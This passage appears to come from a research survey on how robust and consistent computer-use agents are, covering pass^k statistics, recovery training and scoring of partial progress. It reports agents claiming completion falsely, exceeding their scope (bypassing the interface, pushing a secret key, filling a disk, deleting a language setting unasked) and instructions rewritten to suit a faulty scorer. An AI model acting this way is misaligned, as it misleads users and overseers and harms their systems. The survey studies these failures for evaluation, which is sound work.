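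The researchers chose 38 OSWorld-Verified tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed. Plover first attempted all of them without help and succeeded on 12. Of the other 26, it partly completed 10 and failed 16. The researchers then repeated these 26 tasks with a person watching, who stepped in an average of 2.04 times per task. Each correction typically took less than half a minute.

With help, 17 of the 26 runs succeeded completely, 6 succeeded in part and 3 failed. All 10 earlier partial successes became complete. The corrections used only what was visible on the screen. For example, one correction was to use the supplier menu on the left instead of the archived list.

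The helper was the first author, who knew the system well, so Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper bound on what users could achieve. The experiment also had no second round without help, and a few of the 17 tasks might have succeeded on another attempt anyway, since a third of the original 38 "failed" tasks had succeeded as soon as Plover tried them. The improvement is still too large to be mainly luck.

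Help worked best when the problem was confined to one place and worst when an early planning error had affected many later steps, because correcting one step no longer fixed the whole task. Such planning errors accounted for two of the three remaining failures. This matches the decline with error depth in GUI-RobustEval and suggests that a person should check the plan before the agent starts, as well as watch what it does.

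### Training on mistakes

Developers would rather have agents that need no helper. Most training examples show tasks going well, and the corrections in human recordings mainly concern slips that are visible at once. Bu and colleagues therefore developed RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis), which lets agents make their own mistakes and then records ways out of them. For each of 20,000 tasks, it builds a tree of runs:

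1. An agent attempts the task four times, and a judge model sorts the runs into successes and failures.
2. In the successful runs, the program looks for a fragile state, where the agent could easily have gone wrong. It replays the run to that point and lets the agent continue, which often reveals a new kind of failure.
3. In the failed runs, another model compares neighbouring branches of the tree, locates the mistake and writes advice. The program replays the run to the erroneous state, and a model continues from there with the advice.
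4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for 32 rounds, which gives 68 runs per task.

To find fragile states, the program samples several possible next actions, and a critic model judges each one. If r is the share it judges correct, the state's score is

f = (1 − r) + c√(ln(V′ + 1) / (V + 1)),

where V and V′ count how often the program has already branched from this state and from the one before it, and c is a constant. The first term favours states where the agent often errs, and the second favours states the program has rarely tried.

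In one example, the agent had finished changing a computer's language settings, but after branching it removed English from the list, though nobody had asked it to. The advice was to restore English, and in the new run the agent did so. During training, the model learns to reproduce only the correct steps. The history it reads still includes earlier mistakes, so it learns to respond to them without learning to make them.

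Bu and colleagues call a step reflective if the agent recognises an earlier mistake and sets out to correct it. They varied the share of such steps in a training set of 100,000 and measured success on OSWorld.

| Reflective steps | Average success | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 19.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| 15% | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 18.6% | 11.5% |
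| 30% | 14.8% | 7.8% |

The model did best with about 10% reflective steps, and did worse with 30% than with none. The exact peak is uncertain, because elsewhere Bu and colleagues report 18.5% for a model trained without reflective steps, so differences of a point or so may be noise. The drop at 30% is much larger, and a shortage of ordinary examples can't explain it, because a training set half the size still gave 19.4%.

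More likely, the model learned to flag mistakes where there were none. Even the final version, trained with 10% reflective steps, sometimes did this. In one run, the agent treated a partly loaded shopping page as the wrong page and clicked the back button twice, although it could have continued from there.

Whose mistakes the model learns from also matters. Adding corrections from human recordings raised success from 15.3% to 16.1%, while adding the same number from RoTS instead raised it to 18.8%. This is consistent with the idea behind DAgger that agents should train on the states they reach themselves. On GUI-RobustEval, most of the benefit came from recoveries of up to five steps.

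The final models were trained on 800,000 steps. The next table compares their OSWorld results with those of other agents, at a limit of about 50 steps per run.

| Agent | Average success | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoTS-32B | 47.4% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 41.0% | 21.1% |
| RoTS-7B | 36.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.1% | 15.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.3% | 9.5% |

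These scores are far below those of the best current systems, but they show that RoTS-32B is more consistent than OpenCUA-32B. The number of tasks RoTS-32B solved in all four runs was 71% of the number it solved in an average run, compared with 45% for OpenCUA-32B. Recovery training may not be the only reason, because the RoTS models could have picked up some of their consistency from Qwen3-VL-Plus, which supplied the advice and the recovery runs and reaches 70% by the same measure. The experiment that varied the share of reflective steps is a cleaner comparison, because the training method and the amount of data stayed the same. Raising the share from zero to 10% increased average success by a quarter and success in all four runs by three quarters.

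## Repeated runs of the same task

Before testers blame an interface change for a lower score, they need to know how much an agent's results vary when nothing has changed.

*ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual interface components, reports two identical runs of 278 tasks for several small models. In one setting, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate differed by 1.1 percentage points across the two, but the result changed on about 25 tasks. If the vendor had updated the software between the runs, a tester could have concluded that the update broke about a dozen tasks.

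Overall scores can also vary more than this. The score of OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across three runs of *PPT-Eval* (2026), a set of PowerPoint tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. It found the largest variation on complex tasks that use several applications, where an early difference between two runs can grow over more steps.

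### Pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Testers don't know p and have to estimate it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. Putting 0.7 into the formula gives a pass^3 of 0.34, but this method gives results that are too high on average, because cubing exaggerates overestimates of p more than underestimates. A better method looks at every possible set of three runs among the ten. There are 120 such sets, and 35 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. For c successes in n runs,

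pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. These estimates are right on average because any k of the runs have a probability pᵏ of all succeeding. In the example, only one of the 120 sets contains three failures, so pass@3 is 0.99.

A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks. The four-out-of-four scores of the RoTS models, for example, are pass^4 with n = 4. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different results:

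| Agent | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 94% | 22% |

The first agent is easier to work with because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, users can learn to avoid tasks that always fail.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) scores programs with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This suits code because a tester can generate several candidates and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, because customer service agents have to serve every customer correctly. Pass^k also suits unattended computer use better, because a failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

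### Paired tests

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two statistical tests to check whether a change in conditions affects an agent's consistency. Both tests compare results on the same task with and without the change, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the comparison.

McNemar's test sorts tasks into those the agent solves on every run and those it doesn't. It then counts the tasks that improve (b) and the tasks that get worse (c) under the new conditions. If the change has no effect, the two counts should be about equal. The test statistic is

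χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 30 improvements and 10 losses, it is 10. With 110 improvements and 90 losses, it is only 2, although the net gain is again 20 tasks.

The same formula works for single runs. For the interrupted phone tasks in D-GARA, it gives 2.96 for GPT-4o and 41.7 for AgentCPM-GUI.

McNemar's test ignores a task that goes from one success in three runs to two in three. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test leaves out tasks whose number of successes stays the same and ranks the rest by the size of the change. It then checks whether the ranks of the improvements add up to more than the ranks of the losses. The Wilcoxon test is therefore better at detecting small gains spread over many tasks.

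### Why agents are inconsistent

In ten runs of OSWorld, GPT-5 with Agent S3 solved 78% of tasks at least once (pass@10) and 36% every time (pass^10), so its results were mixed on about 42% of tasks. To look for the causes, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one condition at a time, with three runs per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3).

| Condition | GPT-5 with Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
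|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

A likely cause of differences between runs is the randomness in how a language model picks its words. Setting the model's temperature to 0 makes it always pick the most likely word, but runs can still differ. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 coding tasks had different results in two runs at temperature 0. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore also used a method of computing the model's output that doesn't depend on which other requests the server is handling.

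In tests of three smaller models, removing randomness raised Pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Giving Qwen a fixed plan as well only brought it back to 21.9%. Randomness may help an agent get out of a dead end, and without it the agent can make the same wrong choice on every run.

The models also remained inconsistent. OpenCUA solved 25.9% of tasks in an average run, but 18.0% in all three runs. The rest of the variation presumably comes from the computer, for instance when a window loads a little later or the clock shows a different time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores. A company that will run an agent at a temperature of 1 should test it at that temperature.

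### Wallpaper, icons and the dock

The cosmetic changes were to the wallpaper, cursor size, icon style, time zone and position of the dock (the bar that holds the application icons). Only Claude's drop was significant, with a net loss of 20 tasks.

Claude's average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5% in the changed condition. That condition included one of the normal runs, along with one run on each of two altered desktops, so the drop understates the effect of the changes. If the normal run was typical, Claude solved about 66% of tasks on the altered desktops, a loss of 4 points. That is a modest loss, but a large one for changes that a person would barely notice. The experiment doesn't show which change was responsible. Moving the dock is a more likely cause than changing the wallpaper, because it changes where the agent has to click.

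### Clearer instructions and the scoring script

Some inconsistency comes from instructions with more than one reasonable meaning. One OSWorld task is to make Times New Roman the default font, which could apply to the open document or to all future ones. An agent whose interpretation varies between runs will pass some and fail others.

To remove such ambiguities, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each instruction with access to the program that scores the task. Pass^3 rose significantly for GPT-5 (12.2 points) and Claude (6.1 points). Kimi's gain of 2.5 points was not significant by McNemar's test, but its number of successes per task rose significantly.

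The new instructions describe what the scoring program accepts, which can differ from what the user wants. In one task, the user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines. The faulty scoring program accepts only three pieces of text, so GPT-5 changed "five" to "three", and the agent went from failing all three runs to succeeding in all three. In another task, GPT-5 misread the name of a scoring function, so the new instruction was to make a picture darker instead of brighter. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, 20 because they made the task impossible and 5 because they gave away the answer. They kept the instruction to find three addresses as an example of one that better matches the scoring program.

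The gain therefore combines two effects that the experiment can't separate. A user could easily explain which default font they mean, but wouldn't ask for three addresses when they need five. The second effect also means that some original failures weren't the agent's fault.

The retries have a similar limitation, because after each failure a simulated user with access to the scoring information told the agent what was wrong. When asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude did so and failed, because the program checks a different setting. The simulated user then gave Claude the name of that setting and the required value. Even the simpler kind of retry needs someone to recognise that the task has failed.

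In a final experiment, the agents received both the clearer instructions and advice drawn from their own earlier runs of the same task. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and then mostly recovered. Such advice could help a company that repeats the same job every week, but in this experiment the researchers told the system which earlier runs had succeeded.

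### Newer agents

Newer models can be far more consistent on OSWorld. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks that they chose to represent the benchmark. It solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. It therefore solved 88% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 84% every time (pass^5), so extra attempts hardly helped.

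The six failures may be due more to the tasks than to the agent. Configurations of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 all reached the same top score of 91.6%, which suggests that they all fail the same few tasks, perhaps because of faulty scoring.

Consistency also depends on the benchmark. On *E-Bench* (2026), where agents call software tools, GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3) and 57.6% in all three (pass^3). In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times on 108 long professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, the outcomes of 18 to 46% of tasks varied between pass, partial success and failure across runs.

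### A script that never looks at the screen

Even perfect consistency on OSWorld wouldn't prove that an agent is robust, because every run starts from the same stored state. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, demonstrated this with a script of about one megabyte that blindly repeated the clicks and keystrokes recorded from a frontier model's successful runs. The model was Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 for the other two benchmarks.

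| Benchmark | Model | Script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld, 96 of 201 tasks | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script does as well as the model on OSWorld even though it gets no view of the screen, but its lead is too small to be meaningful. D'Oro and colleagues explain this result with a short proof. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of recording at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the task always starts from the same state and the software always responds the same way, a successful run will work again when replayed. The script's expected score is therefore the model's pass@k. With enough recorded runs, it would approach 100% on any benchmark whose tasks the model can sometimes solve.

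Real software is only roughly predictable from run to run. A small change in a screenshot, such as a different time on the clock, can lead a model to choose another action, but it doesn't affect a script. This may explain why the script can do well on OSWorld even though models still vary there when run without randomness.

The result shows that an OSWorld score can't distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that has learned a sequence of clicks and would fail after a redesign. It doesn't show that Claude had memorised OSWorld, since the script needed Claude's successful runs to copy.

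### Varied starting states

DigiWorld, which D'Oro and colleagues built to prevent this, has 15 simulated Android apps and 387 task templates. It varies the task details, app data, visual theme and starting screen, for more than 3.2 million combinations. Programs remove combinations in which the task is impossible or already complete. The script succeeded only at simple tasks, such as opening a contact list, where the button is always in the same place.

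Varying one factor at a time can also show what an agent is sensitive to. Claude's success rate on a task differed by an average of 16 points when only the theme changed, 19 when only the task details changed, 17 when only the data changed and 14 when only the starting screen changed. These are absolute differences, so gains and losses don't cancel out, and ordinary variation between runs increases all four. The figures can't show how much harm a new theme does without a comparable figure for two sets of runs under identical conditions.

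### How uncertain is a score?

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula for a success rate p̂ from R runs, known as the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / R).

If an agent succeeds in three of three runs, this gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if three runs could prove that it never fails. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With z = 1.96, it is

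[p̂ + z²/2R ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²)] / (1 + z²/R).

The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 100% after three successes in three runs, and from 40% to 89% after seven in ten. In simulations with three runs per condition, the Wald interval contained the true value 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

To measure how much the score on a whole benchmark varies, D'Oro and colleagues use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results. In their simulation, when the bootstrap resampled only the runs, its intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. This rose to 56% when it also resampled the starting conditions, and to 95% when it resampled the task templates as well.

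The narrow intervals fail because they reflect only how much the score would vary if the same tasks were repeated, which can be very little. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a coding agent for which 93 of 128 tasks were each solved either in every run or in none. Its total score varied between runs by about 1.0 point, while a formula that treats all the runs as equally likely to succeed gives 1.75. The smaller figure is the right one for checking whether an update changed the results on those 128 tasks. Predicting the agent's success on other tasks requires a wider interval.

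Even the full bootstrap treats DigiWorld's 15 apps as fixed, so its intervals don't account for how success would vary on other apps. That variation can be large. In AnyAppBench, average success ranged from 9% to 85% across contacts apps.

### Many versions or many runs

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between running many versions of an interface once and running a few versions many times. Suppose there are N versions with K runs each. Let σ² be the variance of the agent's success rate between versions and ν the average variance between runs of the same version. The variance of the overall score is then

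σ²/N + ν/(NK).

If the total number of runs, NK, is fixed, the second term stays constant and the first shrinks as N grows. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) therefore recommends running each version once. For example, if σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.15, the standard error is 5.6 points with 60 versions run once each, and 9.6 points with six versions run ten times each.

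Single runs can't show whether an agent failed because of a particular version of the software or would sometimes have failed anyway. A company that has already installed one version should run the agent on it repeatedly, because the agent's results on the other 59 versions matter much less.

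## How to score partial progress and the way a run ends

Suppose an agent has to file an expense report on a company website. The task has six parts: entering the date, the amount and the category, attaching the receipt, choosing a manager to approve the report, and clicking Submit. But an update has removed the Submit button, and the site offers no other way to send the report.

Four agents complete the first five parts and then look for the button. The first saves a draft and tells the user the report still has to be submitted. The second also saves a draft but says it has submitted the report. The third keeps clicking the empty space where the button used to be until it runs out of steps. The fourth deletes the draft to start again and then gives up. A checking program that looks for a submitted report gives all four runs a zero.

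A subgoal score, the share of a task's intermediate goals that a run achieved, doesn't distinguish between the first two agents. Both get 5/6, although the second agent's user will wait for money that won't arrive. The fourth agent may also get 5/6, because an evaluator that credits each part as soon as the agent completes it doesn't subtract anything when the agent deletes the draft. If the evaluator checks only the final state, the fourth agent gets zero.

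### Six ways a run can end

To tell these runs apart, an evaluator needs to know how much of the task the agent completed, what state it left the computer in and what it told the user.

| Ending | In the expense example | What the evaluator has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The agent finds another permitted way to submit, if there is one | The whole goal, and any side effects of the detour |
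| Partial result, accurately reported | The draft is there, and the user knows it isn't submitted | Subgoals in the final state; the closing report |
| Safe stop | The agent sees at the start that the button is missing, changes nothing and reports this | The state before and after; the closing report |
| False completion | The agent says it has submitted the report | The closing report against the final state |
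| Exhaustion of steps | The agent clicks until the limit | Why the run ended; repeated actions without effect |
| Damage | The draft is gone | The state before and after, including files the task didn't mention |

A run can have more than one of these endings. If an agent deletes the draft and then reports success, the evaluator should record both damage and a false completion. Averaging these with subgoal progress into one score would let five completed subgoals make up for a deleted file.

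An agent can also reach the goal and not notice. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of them it never reported this and mostly kept moving around instead. A computer-use agent that kept acting after it finished could file the same expense report twice.

### The state an agent leaves behind

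*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published scheme. It tested six agents on 28 Windows workflows, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records, and compared each agent's own report with the state of the files and databases afterwards. A "valid success" reaches the goal, and an "invalid success" is a run that the agent reports as successful although the result is wrong. A "valid failure" leaves the monitored data in an acceptable state, and an "invalid failure" doesn't. The table shows the number of runs of each kind for four of the agents when they were given instructions written by experts.

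| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

In one invalid success, the agent reported that it had added a patient and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A clinic would probably prefer a failed run that changed nothing, because someone would only have to repeat the task rather than find and correct a wrong record.

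Reintjes and colleagues call the share of runs that end in a valid success or a valid failure "atomicity". GPT-5.4 scores 100% and is almost useless, so atomicity is informative only alongside the success rate. It also has two problems as a measure of graceful degradation. First, a timeout that changes nothing counts as a valid failure, just like a deliberate stop with a clear explanation. Second, a failed run usually counts as valid only if the monitored data is unchanged, so the first agent in the expense example could get an invalid failure for saving the draft. Testers can avoid the second problem by listing the draft as an acceptable partial result before the test.

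Each agent had only one run per workflow, so small differences between agents mean little.

*OSWorld 2.0* checks for side effects that an ordinary success test would miss. One agent pushed a project containing a secret key to GitLab, a site for sharing code. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files, which filled the disk. XLANG Lab also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs, for instance by reading data directly from a web application's internal state. In the expense example, an agent might send the report to the server without using the page. That could be a recovery or a breach of the company's rules, depending on what the user has permitted, so the tester also has to decide in advance which it is.

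### When stopping is right

An agent should stop if it has no permitted way left to finish the task, or if the remaining ways risk more than finishing is worth. Let p be the chance that further attempts succeed, V the value of finishing and L the expected loss from delay and accidents. Continuing makes sense as long as pV is greater than L. If the agent has searched the site's menus and help pages for a way to submit and found none, p is close to zero. An agent that stops before searching is fragile, even if its report is honest, because p may still be high.

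A single run can't show whether an agent stopped because it recognized an impossible task or because it gave up too easily, since both kinds of agent may leave the same draft and message. The tester needs two versions of the site, one with the Submit button moved to a menu and one with the button removed. A good agent finishes the task in the first version and stops in the second. A simple score is the share of impossible tasks on which the agent stops, minus the share of possible tasks on which it stops. An agent that always stops or never stops scores zero.

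*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes how to build such pairs for agents that call software tools. The method collects successful runs of a solvable task and removes the tools that every run used. The task may still be solvable by a route that none of those runs took. On the expense site, for example, pressing Enter might still submit the form. Someone should therefore try to solve the altered task before scoring agents on it.

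Agents that start work straight away seem to be bad at recognising impossible tasks. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), the best agent, which used GPT-5.2, handled only 25% of the impossible tasks correctly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes one run in which Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, before YouTube existed, and kept scrolling through videos sorted by date.

A separate check before the run does much better. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus that first inspects files, windows and web pages without changing anything, then decides whether the task is feasible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible OSWorld tasks and none of the possible ones, so it would score 74 points on the measure above. At the other extreme, GPT-5.4 failed 27 of LegacyWorld's 28 workflows without doing damage. Claude Opus 4.6 completed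 22 of the 28, so most of the workflows GPT-5.4 failed must have been possible.

But a check at the start can't detect a button that disappears later, or an obstacle that becomes visible only on the last page of a form. The agent has to notice these problems while it is working.

### Subgoals in OSWorld-Pro

The most detailed data on partial progress comes from NVIDIA's *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which splits 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. The agent can attempt most subgoals only after completing the earlier ones. For each step of the recorded runs, human annotators noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

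New runs are too expensive to label by hand, so GPT-5.6 Sol judges them. It agreed with the annotators in 94.1% of cases on whether a run had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second human.

Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this set of 305 tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The score is the share of tasks on which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so it gives no partial credit despite the labels for partial progress. The tasks differ from OSWorld's, so the 7.7-point gap shows only that this set is somewhat harder. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.7%, but with this many tasks a difference of two points could easily be chance.

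The share of subgoals completed gives a different ranking.

| Model | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer tasks than Claude Opus 5 but more subgoals, so its failed runs must have got further. A rough estimate, assuming every task had the same number of feasible subgoals, is that Sol missed about 27% of them in an average failed run and Opus 5 about 59%. A plain success rate doesn't show this difference, but a user who can finish the last few steps by hand might prefer Sol because of it.

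How far a failed run gets also depends on where the obstacle is. If an update removes the "New report" button instead of Submit, even an agent that reacts perfectly scores 0/6. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving infeasible subgoals out of the count. But with Submit left out, all four agents in the expense example would pass with 5/5, including the one that deleted the draft, because a subgoal counts as completed if any step completed it.

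Wang and colleagues also counted the steps agents spend on infeasible subgoals. The average was 9.5 for Claude Opus 5, 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.7 for MiniMax M3. They take the low number for Opus 5 as a sign that it recognises infeasible subgoals quickly. But Opus 5 spent only 10.5 steps on feasible subgoals that it failed to complete, so it may simply give up early on anything difficult. In one run, though, it was stuck on a subgoal for 59 steps, doing things unrelated to the task.

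The judge is also weakest on this point. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 5.1% of cases infeasible, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators. It is hard to tell from a recording whether a menu option doesn't exist or the agent just hasn't found it yet, and human annotators also agreed less about feasibility than about completion.

One group of 79 tasks runs on unusual Linux versions and desktop designs. Claude Opus 5 scored 74.7% on these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, about the same as on the other tasks. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next scored 32.9%, compared with 66.7% on tasks with rarely tested applications. Differences between the tasks in the two groups could explain part of this gap, but 34 points is hard to explain without some trouble with unfamiliar desktops.

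### Full and partial scores on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 long workflows, such as an expense claim, with an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The evaluator checks all of them, in no fixed order, in the final state, so an agent gets no credit for work it later undid. When XLANG Lab released the benchmark in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the workflows in full and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

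These two numbers also determine how far the agents got on the workflows they didn't finish, which the last column shows.

| Model, June 2026 | Completed in full | Average partial score | Average score of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
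| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished more workflows. Someone who wants a first draft would be about equally happy with either, while a company that submits the result without checking it needs the higher rate of full completion.

Agents fully completed fewer workflows as the workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer workflow. Partial scores stayed much higher, so the agents did much useful work on long workflows but got some details wrong.

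Later scores look far better. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports that Sai, an agent from the company Simular, scored 73% in August, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 70.57% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%. The article calls this a success rate and concludes that Sai could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human help, but it doesn't mention that the benchmark has two scores.

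The 73% is almost certainly a partial score. Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model than Opus 5, completes only 41.7% of the workflows in full, so Opus 5 is very unlikely to complete 70%. The 73% is therefore comparable with the 54.8% from June, not the 20.6%, and Sai probably finishes well under half of the workflows. Going from 54.8% to 73% in two months is still rapid progress.

Even two partial scores may not be comparable. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its own tests. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses Qwen3.7-Plus both to grade the open-ended parts and to simulate the user, while XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. *LongHorizon-Harness* also lets its agent run shell commands, which do many jobs without the screen. An agent that edits files this way avoids many of the interface problems that a robustness test is meant to measure.

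### Changes in the middle of a task

In ten of the workflows, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working. In one, the agent has to enter approved purchases in a spreadsheet, and a message changes the rules while the agent is reading an earlier request. A later correction changes the budget and the supplier. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval, and GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row. On these ten workflows, both models had partial scores of about 45%, only slightly below their averages on the whole benchmark, but ten tasks are too few to conclude much more.

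Changes that no message announces are harder for agents to handle. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had agents book a clinic appointment and changed its location after the agents had seen it. An agent that returned to the earlier page would have seen the new location. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 runs when the confirmation page gave no hint, in 2 of 16 when it included a reminder to check, with a link, and in 15 of 16 when it showed the current location.

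In a second task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim, and the payment limit changed after it had read the policy. Opus 5 rechecked the policy on its own and was right in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in only one of ten runs, but in nine of ten when the page showed the current policy. Opus 5 behaved very differently in two similar tasks, so a result from one application is weak evidence about another.

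These failures are difficult to classify because an agent that reports that a booking is correct may have accurately described what it saw, even though its report is false by the end of the run. An evaluator has to check what was on the agent's screen as well as the final state to tell whether the agent was careless. Kadu and colleagues also count a run only if the change happened after the agent had seen the old value and the task was still solvable, so that a fault in the test isn't mistaken for a failure of the agent.

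### A cliff or a slope

Cristescu, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *UI-CUBE* that performance fell sharply on complex tasks, instead of showing the gradual decline known as graceful degradation. Five models succeeded on 67 to 85% of 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date, but on only 9 to 19% of 90 complex ones, such as filing expenses in a copy of a business application. They call this a "capability cliff" and attribute it to fundamental limits in memory, planning and keeping track of the state of a task.

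The drop is real, but the conclusion goes too far. Two levels of difficulty are too few to show whether performance falls suddenly or gradually. Scores also fell for people who didn't know the applications, from 97.9% to 61.2%. And errors accumulate in long tasks, so an agent that gets 80% of simple interactions right would complete only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of workflows that need eight of them, even with no new weakness in memory or planning.

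All the authors work for UiPath, which sells automation software to businesses and tested its own agent alongside the others. The company therefore has an interest in how ready for business use general models appear, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. The models tested are more than a year old.

Benchmarks with more levels of task length or complexity show a more gradual decline in completion. On *OSWorld 2.0*, full completion declines across several levels of task length, with small fluctuations. In *WindowsWorld*, Gemini 3 Flash completed 35.9% of the simplest tasks and 16.7% of the most complex feasible ones.

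Neither kind of result measures graceful degradation, however, because longer and more complex tasks are different tasks. A tester should keep the task the same and make the disturbance worse in stages. For the expense report, the Submit button could first change colour, then move to a menu, then move and get a new name, and finally disappear. The success rate must be zero at the last stage, so the tester should also plot how often each of the other endings occurs at each stage.

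Reintjes and colleagues did something close to this in two stages. In the second, they replaced the experts' instructions with ones a model had written from a screen recording. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 22 valid successes to 14, but its valid failures rose from 3 to 11 and its invalid runs stayed at 3, so the worse instructions made it less useful but not more harmful. Kimi K2.5's invalid runs also stayed the same, but at 10 of 28.

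### False completion

A closing report is the easiest evidence to collect about how a run ended, and often the only evidence the user looks at. Kumar and colleagues compared their agent's closing reports with the results of 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent completed 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the 71 failures (90%), it ended the run by claiming success. Of the other seven, six reached the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The agent never used the action for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls to the model.

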